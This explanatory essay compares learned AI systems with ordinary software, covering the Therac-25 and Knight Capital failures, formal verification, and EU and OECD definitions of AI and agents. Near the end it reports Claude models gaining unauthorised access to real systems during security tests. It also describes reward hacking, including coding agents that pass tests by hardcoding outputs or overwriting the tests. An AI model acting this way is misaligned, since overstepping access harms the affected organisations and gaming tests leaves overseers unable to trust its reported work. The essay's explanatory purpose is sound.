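# How modern AI systems differ from narrow software tools, and how they fail

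## How ordinary software fails

Software is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. For most of the history of computing, people wrote those instructions by hand, and each program had one fixed job, such as calculating wages or controlling a lift. The engineers who build such a narrow tool know roughly which inputs it will get and which outputs it should give. Since about 2010, a second method has spread, in which developers collect examples of a task and a training procedure finds the behaviour that fits them. The result, called a model, can recognise faces or translate a letter even though nobody wrote rules for those tasks. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) is made this way, though definitions of AI vary between laws and standards.

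People who build and regulate modern AI systems disagree about how much the differences between AI and older software matter for safety. Some think AI fails in ways that older software could not, while others see familiar failures on a larger scale. It is hard to judge these views without knowing how older software fails and what usually keeps its failures from doing harm.

### Models, weights and agents

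A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with weights set more or less at random. The training program feeds in an example, compares the model's output with the desired output, and expresses the gap as a single number, the loss. It then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the step size. Repeated over enormous numbers of examples, these steps produce a function that does the task well. Large models have many billions of weights. No engineer picks any of them, and the model's file contains numbers where an ordinary program would have readable rules.

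A language model is trained on text. It takes a passage, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for each possible next token. To write an answer, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Developers usually train the model further on good answers, on people's ratings and on tasks whose results a computer can check.

A language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program that supplies a task and a list of tools, such as running code or sending a message. When the model's output contains a request for a tool in the agreed format, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating this until the task is finished. A mistake that would only have been a poor suggestion in a chat window can therefore become an action. Agents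 are widely used for programming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people had with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers had a vocabulary for software going wrong long before modern AI. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets it out as a minimum on which different specialties could agree. A failure is an event in which the service a user receives departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

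Suppose a programmer writes a billing program and forgets about leap years. The omission is a fault, and it can lie dormant for a long time. On 29 February the program calculates and stores a wrong date, which is an error. If the date goes out on a bill, the program has failed. If a later step overwrites the date first, the customer never notices. When one part of a system passes a wrong result to another, the second part receives a fault from outside, which can lead to another error and failure there.

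Some faults are easy to find because engineers can trigger them at will. Others, which Avižienis and colleagues call elusive, depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Most of the faults that remain in large, complex programs are elusive, which partly explains why a system can run well for years and then hurt somebody.

### What keeps faults from doing harm

A specification states what a system must do. Without one, nobody can settle whether a surprising output is a failure. But a specification can itself be faulty, for example because it omits something or makes an unwarranted assumption, so a program can comply with it fully and still be unacceptable to its users. Avižienis and colleagues therefore define failure against what the system is meant to do, and treat the specification as something that may also be wrong. They accept that this leaves some failures open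 to dispute, and that people may recognise them only by their effects.

A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the specification, so testing can cover only a sample of what the program might do. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. Most real programs have far more possible inputs, and their behaviour may also depend on timing.

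Testing a sample of cases is useful partly because the program stays the same. As long as engineers keep to a fixed version, last month's test results still describe the software running today, and a fault they repair stays repaired. Each change makes some of that evidence out of date, so careful teams test again after every change.

Redundancy means having more than one way to do the same job. Hardware wears out at different times in different machines, so a second identical computer protects well against a broken chip, but not against a repeatable design fault, because both copies of the program contain the same mistake. To protect against design faults of this kind, Avižienis and colleagues require separate designs and separate implementations. Without them, the system is open to a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason.

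The last safeguard is a person who can notice trouble and stop the system. This works only if the person gets a warning in time and has reason to take it seriously. People were at the controls throughout both the Therac-25 and Knight Capital accidents, and both are documented in enough detail to trace how the safeguards failed.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that could treat a tumour with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the machine, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. At least three died of the overdose or its complications. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

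The best-documented accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, which had by then treated more than 500 patients on its machine. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining fields and switched on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a delivered dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. Since the machine often paused for trivial reasons, she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock from the first pulse and was getting up from the table when the second hit him. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor did not work. He had been prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations put the actual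 dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the accident.

The failure depended on timing, to within seconds. Several tasks ran at the same time on the machine's computer and communicated through shared variables. One task read the treatment mode, looked up the matching beam settings and then set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds. During that time it was supposed to check for edits at the keyboard. Leveson and Turner trace the fault to a flag. The task checked for edits only while the flag was on, but a timing routine turned it off after the first of several passes. An edit made after that appeared on the operator's screen but did not change the beam settings. Another task did use the new entry, and moved the turntable, which sat in the beam's path, to match it. As a result, the turntable was positioned for electrons while the beam was set for X-rays, which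 require a far more intense beam. The software did not check for this mismatch.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction and suggested an electrical problem. The centre found none and resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then repeated the sequence with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. They found that it occurred only when she typed the correction quickly.

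The older Therac-20 offers a nearly controlled comparison, because it shared some of the Therac-25's software, including the fault that killed patients on the newer machine. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 at the University of Chicago blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students arrived and edited the entries in unusual ways. The physicist there traced this to the same bug. Nobody was harmed, because the Therac-20 had independent protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on. When AECL designed the Therac-25, it relied more on software for this protection and chose not to duplicate all of the hardware interlocks.

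The frequent warnings were part of the problem. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the investigation, many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had learned in training that there were so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. Operators who see frequent, unexplained errors and believe an overdose is virtually impossible will press "P" to continue treatment.

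The manufacturer, AECL, had no better grounds for its confidence. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the malfunction, and then claimed that its repair had improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, asked about a patient's burns in early 1986, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused them. Its 1983 safety analysis had excluded software errors, yet assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" without justification. One programmer had written the software over several years, and AECL later admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it had no single test plan for the software.

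AECL's first remedy after Tyler was to have hospitals remove the cap of the "cursor up" key and tape its contacts open. The FDA judged the notice inadequate and later demanded rigorous testing after every change to the software. While the two sides negotiated, a second patient in Yakima, prescribed 86 rads, received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000. A different coding fault caused this overdose, but Leveson and Turner recount that an AECL manager told the FDA it would have been prevented by the changes planned after Tyler, which had not yet been installed. Those changes included new hardware to shut down the beam, a general safeguard that might have prevented the overdose when repairing the one known bug would not have.

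Returning to the case three decades later, Leveson, in *The Therac-25*, observed that where hardware backups survive at all, software often controls them.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router received a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until the parent was filled. The router failed on 1 August 2012, and about 45 minutes later Knight had taken on positions that would cost it over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the sequence of events. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

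In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a routine that counted executed shares to determine when an order was complete. Engineers moved that routine in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg, because it was no longer in use. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

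When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the count that should have stopped it no longer worked. The 212 parent orders led to 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

Knight had several chances to catch this. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. An internal account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router. The firm's main tool for monitoring risk relied on a person watching a screen, did not display limits, and lagged when volumes were high. Senior staff saw the positions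 growing but could not quickly tell where they came from. To try to fix the problem, Knight then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old code then ran on all eight servers, and the losses grew.

It is hard to blame the technicians much for that step, because going back to the last good version is the standard response to a bad release. That response is sound when people know what the last good version contains, but Knight had two versions running on servers that everyone took to be identical. The SEC concluded that a simple written double-check of the installation could have averted the event. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the agency's market access rule.

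Neither machine learned anything from data. Yet the operators in Tyler could not tell what their machine was doing, Knight's router acted faster than anyone could follow, and neither system had much supervision in practice. Opacity, speed and thin oversight alone are therefore poor evidence that AI fails in a new way. AI may differ more in what happens after a failure. Investigators traced the Tyler overdoses to the handling of one flag and Knight's loss to one server, and engineers could then remove the cause. This is not always possible even with ordinary software, since Leveson and Turner found no way to determine which software errors caused three of the six Therac-25 accidents.

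### Formal verification

Formal verification provides the strongest assurance available for ordinary software. Engineers write the required property as a mathematical statement and construct a proof that the program satisfies it. The statement might be that, for every input up to a certain size, the program finishes without accessing memory it should not. A second program, the proof checker, then checks each step of the proof. Unlike a test, which covers one input, the proof covers every input included in the statement.

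For decades, almost no one could afford this. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) of about 8,700 lines in the programming language C. Its proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for each line of code. In May 2026, Yao wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that expense still kept the technique rare in production.

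Language models are reducing the work that formal verification takes. Their mistakes do little damage in this job because, as Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction*, the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again, so nobody needs to trust the model that wrote it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented Claude's proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, produced with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on generated inputs to try to make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the method turned those existing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input up to 64 megabytes would cause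 a crash. It also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to about 180 million lines.

Comparing 123 libraries with one kernel overstates the progress, because the proofs establish different things. The seL4 proof covers everything in the kernel's specification. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the library proofs mostly concern crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into the code), at 239 test entry points and within a modelled RISC-V chip and Linux system. A program can meet that standard and still compute the wrong answer. Knight's router, for example, lost a great deal of money without crashing. The proofs also apply only to single-threaded programs, while the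 fault at Tyler came from the interaction between tasks running at the same time. Still, the range of what has been proved is widening quickly. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to its published standard, a result closer to seL4's. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a whole Linux program on x86, a family of chips that is more widely used and more difficult than RISC-V.

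No proof checker can decide whether a statement was the right one to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a benchmark for tools that translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements. The benchmark included a deliberately wrong step, which claimed that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. One tool translated the step with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable and a checker would accept it. The same problem can occur in software. If a model writes both the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the specification, a valid proof may be worthless.

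Older accidents suggest that this gap matters a good deal. Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 accidents unusual because coding errors played a part in them. They wrote that most computer-related accidents had come from faulty requirements, which left something out or didn't account for a condition in the software's surroundings. As proofs become easier to produce, they will remove many coding faults from ordinary software, but people will still have to work out what the software should do and write that down correctly.

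## Legal and technical definitions of AI

People who contrast modern AI with older software usually point to five properties: AI systems learn their behaviour from data, serve many purposes, change while in use, act with little supervision and take in several kinds of input. The definitions of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union, on which many others draw, mention only two of these, autonomy and change during use, and neither requires a system to change during use. Both require that a system "infers" how to produce its outputs, and most of the difficulty in deciding what counts as AI comes from interpreting that word.

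### The OECD definition

The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, agreed on its first definition in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. It defined an "AI system" rather than AI because a system is a more tangible subject for policy. *What is AI?*, an OECD commentary on the revision, marks the changes word by word.

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. In 2023 it revised the definition so that the objectives may be "explicit or implicit" and the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It also added "content" to the list of outputs, which covers programs that write text or make pictures. The earlier definition already stated that AI systems vary in autonomy, and the OECD added that they also vary in adaptiveness after deployment.

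The most telling change is that the OECD removed the words "human-defined". A developer who trains a language model to predict the next word sets one explicit goal, but the model also picks up aims from the text it imitates. The OECD accepts that the developer may not know what those aims are, but still holds that the development of any AI system can be traced back to a human who started it.

The OECD describes a continuum between AI and other software, not a sharp boundary. It notes that most people no longer think of software that reads printed text as AI, even though such software uses textbook AI methods. The OECD (2024) meant the definition only to state what counts as an AI system for the purposes of its own recommendation on AI, which can work without a precise boundary. The European Union then put almost the same words into a binding law, so whether a company is breaking the law can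 depend on whether its software counts as AI.

### The seven elements in European law

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and defines an AI system in Article 3(1). The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on the definition in February 2025, when the definition began to apply. The current version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025), dates from July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority.

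The Commission divides the definition into seven elements. An AI system

1. is machine-based;
2. operates with some degree of autonomy;
3. may adapt after deployment;
4. has explicit or implicit objectives;
5. infers from its input how to generate outputs;
6. produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions;
7. can influence a physical or virtual environment through those outputs.

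Several of these conditions exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers quantum computers and even biological systems, as long as they compute. The autonomy requirement excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system can meet it even if a person types in every input, provided that nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. Read literally, even a spreadsheet meets this requirement, because nobody specifies the total it displays. The requirement does not depend on the levels of autonomy that engineers and regulators use elsewhere.

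Adaptiveness is optional because the Act uses the word "may", so a system can lack it entirely and still be AI. The Commission defines adaptiveness as an ability to learn that changes a system's behaviour during use, so that the same input may later produce a different result. The definition of AI does not mention the number or kind of inputs, so it applies in the same way to a filter that reads only e-mail and a car that combines cameras with radar. A system also does not have to serve many purposes, although the Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

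The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation rewrote the definition of a "safety component" in Article 3 and added definitions of small and medium-sized companies, but it left the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) unchanged. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Osborne Clarke, also shows no change to that definition.

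### Inference, objectives and purpose

The Commission calls the capacity to infer "a key, indispensable condition". Engineers normally use "inference" for running a finished model on new input, as when a language model produces the next token. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" more broadly, to also cover the building phase, when a training procedure derives the model from data. A system can therefore qualify even if its weights never change after release.

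A system can qualify as AI under the Act without learning from data, because the Act also recognises "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which people encode facts and rules and the program draws conclusions from them. The Commission sees no conflict between this and ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terms, which defines inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions. A premise can be a fact, a rule or a trained model. So a program can infer even if people wrote all its facts and rules, as long as it combines them into conclusions that nobody wrote down. But the Act's preamble excludes systems that automatically carry out rules defined solely by people, and the two descriptions are uncomfortably similar.

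The definition also refers to a system's objectives, which are internal to the system and which the Commission distinguishes from its intended purpose. A company's virtual assistant, for instance, might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and the intended purpose of helping one department do its work. Achieving that purpose also depends on things outside the system, such as which documents the company supplies and whether staff keep to the right subject. If the company supplies last year's catalogue, the assistant could meet its objective by reporting the prices accurately but fail to help the sales team.

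The consolidated text that Osborne Clarke published takes a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and defines "performance" as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. The intended purpose therefore serves partly as a specification, although sales material is usually too vague to test a program against. A system's objectives may be even harder to determine. The OECD gives the example of a driving system with a rule to stop at red lights. Its designers wrote the rule to avoid accidents and obey the law, but neither aim appears in the system.

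### Seven systems put to the test

Applying the guidelines to particular systems shows how much depends on inference, and how unevenly the Commission treats it.

| System | What determines its behaviour | AI system under the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spreadsheet | Formulas that people write | No |
| Simple thermostat | One fixed temperature rule | No, by implication |
| Learned spam filter | Training on labelled e-mails | Yes |
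| Medical expert system | Facts and rules from doctors | Yes, with unexplained exceptions |
| Minimax chess program | A fixed search and a hand-written scoring rule | No |
| Logistic regression | Training on data | No, at least for some uses |
| Language-model agent | Training, plus a program that gives it tools | Yes |

A simple thermostat meets nearly every part of the definition except inference. It is a machine with an objective, it takes in a temperature, it can run for months without help, and it changes a physical environment. It does not infer, because a person wrote its single rule. The Commission does not discuss thermostats, but it excludes systems that follow "fixed human-programmed rules", which rules out simple thermostats. A thermostat that learned a household's habits from data would probably count as AI.

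Logistic regression is harder. It is a statistical method, much older than modern AI, for estimating the probability that something belongs to a category. The program multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

Here the x's are the inputs, such as how often certain words occur in an e-mail, and the w's and b are weights, which a developer can train the same way as those of a large neural network. The Commission still places "linear or logistic regression methods" outside the definition. It accepts that these models can infer but finds that they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and suggests that many years of established use may be a sign of this.

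This exclusion appears to contradict the Commission's treatment of spam filters. Developers can build a spam filter by training a logistic regression on e-mails that people have labelled, and the Commission describes this kind of training when it gives spam filters as an example of AI. Reading the exclusion narrowly could resolve the contradiction. The exclusion comes under a heading about mathematical optimisation, and its other examples are learned shortcuts that speed up weather models or allocate satellite bandwidth. On that reading, the definition excludes regression that assists such calculations but includes regression that classifies people's messages. This seems the more sensible reading, but the text does not clearly support it. The answer matters to banks, which have long used logistic regression to score loan applicants, a use that the Act treats as high-risk.

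The Commission also excludes simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, because of their performance. It therefore classifies some systems by how people built them, others by how well they work, and regression partly by how old the method is. The law firm Matheson's *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an “AI system”* says businesses did not receive the legal certainty they had hoped for, an understandable complaint given these mixed criteria.

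### The expert system and the chess program

The sharpest conflict in the guidelines is between paragraphs 39 and 48. Paragraph 39 lists the logic- and knowledge-based methods that make a system AI, including expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists, and "search and optimisation methods". The Commission's main example is an early medical diagnosis program that learns nothing from data. Developers gave it the knowledge of a range of doctors so that it could draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms.

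Paragraph 48 excludes "classical heuristics", meaning practical rules for finding a good enough answer, and gives the example of a chess program that uses minimax. Such a program searches several moves ahead and scores each position it reaches, using a formula that a programmer has written. It then works backwards, assuming that it will pick the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent will pick the lowest. Suppose one move lets the opponent choose between positions worth 3 and −5, and another lets the opponent choose between 1 and 0. The first move scores −5 and the second scores 0, so the program plays the second.

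The chess program appears to count as AI under paragraph 39, because it searches, its scoring formula encodes human knowledge of chess, and it arrives at moves that no programmer wrote down. The Commission justifies excluding it on the grounds that such a program needs no prior learning from data and may lack adaptability. But the medical program needs no learning from data either, and adaptiveness is optional elsewhere in the same guidelines.

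The OECD takes the opposite view of chess programs. Its commentary uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of a symbolic AI system, one built on explicit representations rather than on learning. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules for legal moves, and the OECD attributes its good moves largely to "its prodigious ability to reason about future trajectories in the game". The Act sets no complexity threshold that would admit Deep Blue and exclude a hobbyist's far smaller minimax engine, and a minimax program does not start to infer merely because it looks further ahead.

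The Commission might reply that it warned against applying the definition mechanically, and that systems of this kind only "may" fall outside it. That is a fair defence of a text that was difficult to draft, but it gives a company little guidance. Paragraph 39 is also hard to reconcile with a passing reference in paragraph 55 to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", because the Commission does not explain how these differ from the diagnostic program it counts as AI.

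The answer matters little for chess programs, which no one regulates, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. But the same question could arise for a hand-written program that searches for the best allocation of hospital beds or applies a long list of rules to benefit claims. Until the Court of Justice rules on such a case, paragraph 39 is probably the better guide, because it follows the wording of the Act's preamble, while paragraph 48 adds a test of learning that is not in the preamble.

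### Definitions of agents

A language-model agent clearly counts as an AI system under the AI Act, although the Act never mentions agents by name. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, an official FAQ answer, says the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover agents. The law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) explains that an agent typically combines at least one general-purpose model with some kind of interface, and that this combination is an AI system.

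Public bodies have tried to define agents because the word has come to mean many things. *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (2025) proposes treating "agenticness" as a matter of degree, based on how far a system interacts with its surroundings, pursues goals, learns, stays coherent over time and acts autonomously. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) instead compares existing definitions with the elements of the OECD's definition of an AI system.

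According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade publication's account of the paper, all 18 sources reviewed mentioned objectives and outputs, and most mentioned autonomy. Influence on the environment, adaptiveness and inference also came up often, though many sources left inference implicit. Only 4 mentioned data or input. This gap is odd because a misleading web page or an earlier mistake that gets into an agent's input can affect every later step.

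The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes an AI agent from "agentic AI". An agent perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed. Agentic AI generally consists of several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it for longer, with minimal supervision. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency. PPC Land's summary illustrates this with a thermostat, which operates independently but cannot reason about its goals.

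Institutions disagree on what counts as agentic AI. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority, found no universally accepted definition. The European Data Protection Supervisor reserves the term for the coordination of multiple agents, much as the OECD does. Spain's data protection authority requires only one agent, and the Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* says an orchestration layer may coordinate "one or more agents". A single agent that answers customers' e-mails and issues refunds would therefore be agentic AI under the Spanish and Australian definitions, but not under the OECD's. Computer scientists have long counted a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, but the Spanish definition excludes it unless it uses a language model.

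### The "Mind the Gap" critique

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that nearly all of these definitions describe the wrong thing. They compared eleven frameworks, including the AI Act and the OECD's definition of an AI system, with technical material from six developers and found four recurring errors. Some frameworks describe software in terms of human thought, for example by crediting it with judgement. Others equate agentic AI with having several agents. Many treat autonomy as a matter of level, and a few claim that agents learn from experience even though their weights do not change.

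Their case against counting agents is convincing. A single model that can write to a live database and run code may do far more damage than several models that only exchange messages. The potential for damage depends on which tools a system can use and whether anyone has to approve each action. The same argument applies to the OECD paper of February 2026, which was not among the eleven frameworks.

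Osmond and Jego's argument about autonomy is less secure. They hold that a chatbot becomes an agent when a developer puts the model in a loop with tools, and that this is a difference in structure that no sliding scale captures. A system either has such a loop or does not, but loops vary by degree in how many steps they run, what they can change and how often they stop for approval. Osmond and Jego's own definition refers to "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree. It describes the system as "perceiving context" and "planning", the sort of vocabulary they object to when others use it.

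The dispute about learning is over what counts as part of the system. In a standard agent, the weights stay fixed, and the apparent memory is stored text that a program retrieves and inserts into the model's input. Osmond and Jego conclude that "the system has not changed at all", which is true of the model. But a user who makes the same request on Monday and Friday, and gets a different result because of what the agent stored on Wednesday, could reasonably say that the system did change. The Commission describes adaptiveness as self-learning that can produce different results from the same inputs. Whether stored notes meet that description depends on whether they count as part of the input or part of the system.

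The AI Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. Osmond and Jego also argue that this division fails when a company turns a freely available model into an agent by adding a loop and connecting it to the company's customer database. This looks overstated. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, including for their own use. The company can therefore plausibly be the agent's provider, even though somebody else trained the model. Who should pay if the agent deletes the customer records is a separate and less settled question.

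### What the definitions can say about failure

Neither the Therac-25 nor Knight Capital's order router would count as AI under the guidelines, because both followed rules that programmers had written, but they were still unsafe. The definition also covers systems whose failures have little in common. When an expert system gives bad advice, an engineer can look for the rule responsible. A learned spam filter has no such rule, and an agent may send a message or delete a file before anyone notices its mistake.

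The exclusions also do not separate systems by how they fail. A logistic regression that a bank trained on last decade's borrowers can go wrong when the economy changes, just as a neural network can, whether or not the law counts it as AI. The OECD also warns that a simple system may still carry risk, though its safety may be easier to assure.

The separate elements of the definition are more informative than the label "AI system". The OECD notes that if a system adapts after deployment, later changes may invalidate the assurances its makers gave at the start, and the makers would need assurances for every future version under all possible future data. But adaptiveness is optional in the definition, so an engineer who knows only that something is an AI system cannot tell whether to expect its testing to go out of date in this way.

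Obligations under the EU's AI Act depend largely on what a system is for. The Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. These categories help regulators decide which failures deserve attention, and they apply equally whether the cause is a wrong rule, a badly trained model or a careless tool permission. The OECD has suggested that further work could classify AI agents by their autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact.

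## Behaviour learned from data instead of written as rules

The fault behind the Tyler overdoses lay in a few lines of code, which engineers could fix once they had found them. A learned system can do the wrong thing even when the training program adjusts the weights as its programmers intended and the computer runs the finished model correctly. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explained in 2023 that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each part of a network performs, but not why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

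When a trained model fails, the cause may lie in the training examples, in the score that training was meant to raise, or in an assumption about where people would use the model. Developers usually have to change the data or the score, train the model again and repeat the tests, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

### Distribution shift

A test measures how well a model does on that test's own mix of cases. Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 1% of office e-mails and 20% of text messages. If e-mails make up 95% of the test, the measured error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or just under 2%. If a company then uses the same filter on equal numbers of e-mails and texts, the error rises to 10.5%. This kind of difference between the cases in training or testing and the cases in use is called a distribution shift. Real shifts can also bring in cases that no test contained, and the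 overall error can't be calculated this way because the error rate on those cases is unknown.

Models can lose accuracy even when people try hard to avoid a shift in the data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image-recognition models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. The old test therefore understated how often the models would be wrong on new photographs, although the models that did best on it also tended to do best on the new test.

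Today's models learn from far more varied data, but they can still meet conditions that nobody planned for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, so an attack that would have been harmless in simulation reached real systems. This was partly an ordinary human error, and the same instructions might have misled a human tester, at least for a while. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

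### Underspecification

Even when the test cases match real use, many models may fit the training data equally well. Suppose a model predicts a number by calculating w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the inputs x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) then give identical predictions on all the training data, and on any test data from the same source. Which one training produces may depend on the random starting weights. If a user later enters x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the three models output 1, 0 and 5.

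D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this happens in practice. They trained 50 copies of an image-recognition model on the same data with the same code, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged about 76% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at this test would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another. On pixelated versions of the photographs, the copies averaged about 20% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The researchers found similar problems in medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of patients' risks from health records.

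The models in that experiment were small by current standards. Few developers could afford to train 50 copies of a leading language model, so there is little direct evidence of how much a current model's behaviour depends on chance in this way. Developers can reduce the problem by adding training examples in which the competing rules disagree, or by testing on such examples before they choose a model, but in both cases someone first has to think of how the rules might disagree.

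### Reward hacking

In the examples so far, the good and bad models score equally well on the available data, but sometimes the wrong behaviour scores better. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The reward is a stand-in for what the developers want, and a model that scores well without doing what they wanted is reward hacking.

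*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a classic example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race, but they earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored 20% higher on average than human players without finishing the race.

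Coding agents can also earn rewards without doing the task, because their training often rewards programs that pass a set of automatic tests. If a test checks only that a sorting program turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, a program can pass by always printing "1, 2, 3" or by overwriting the test.

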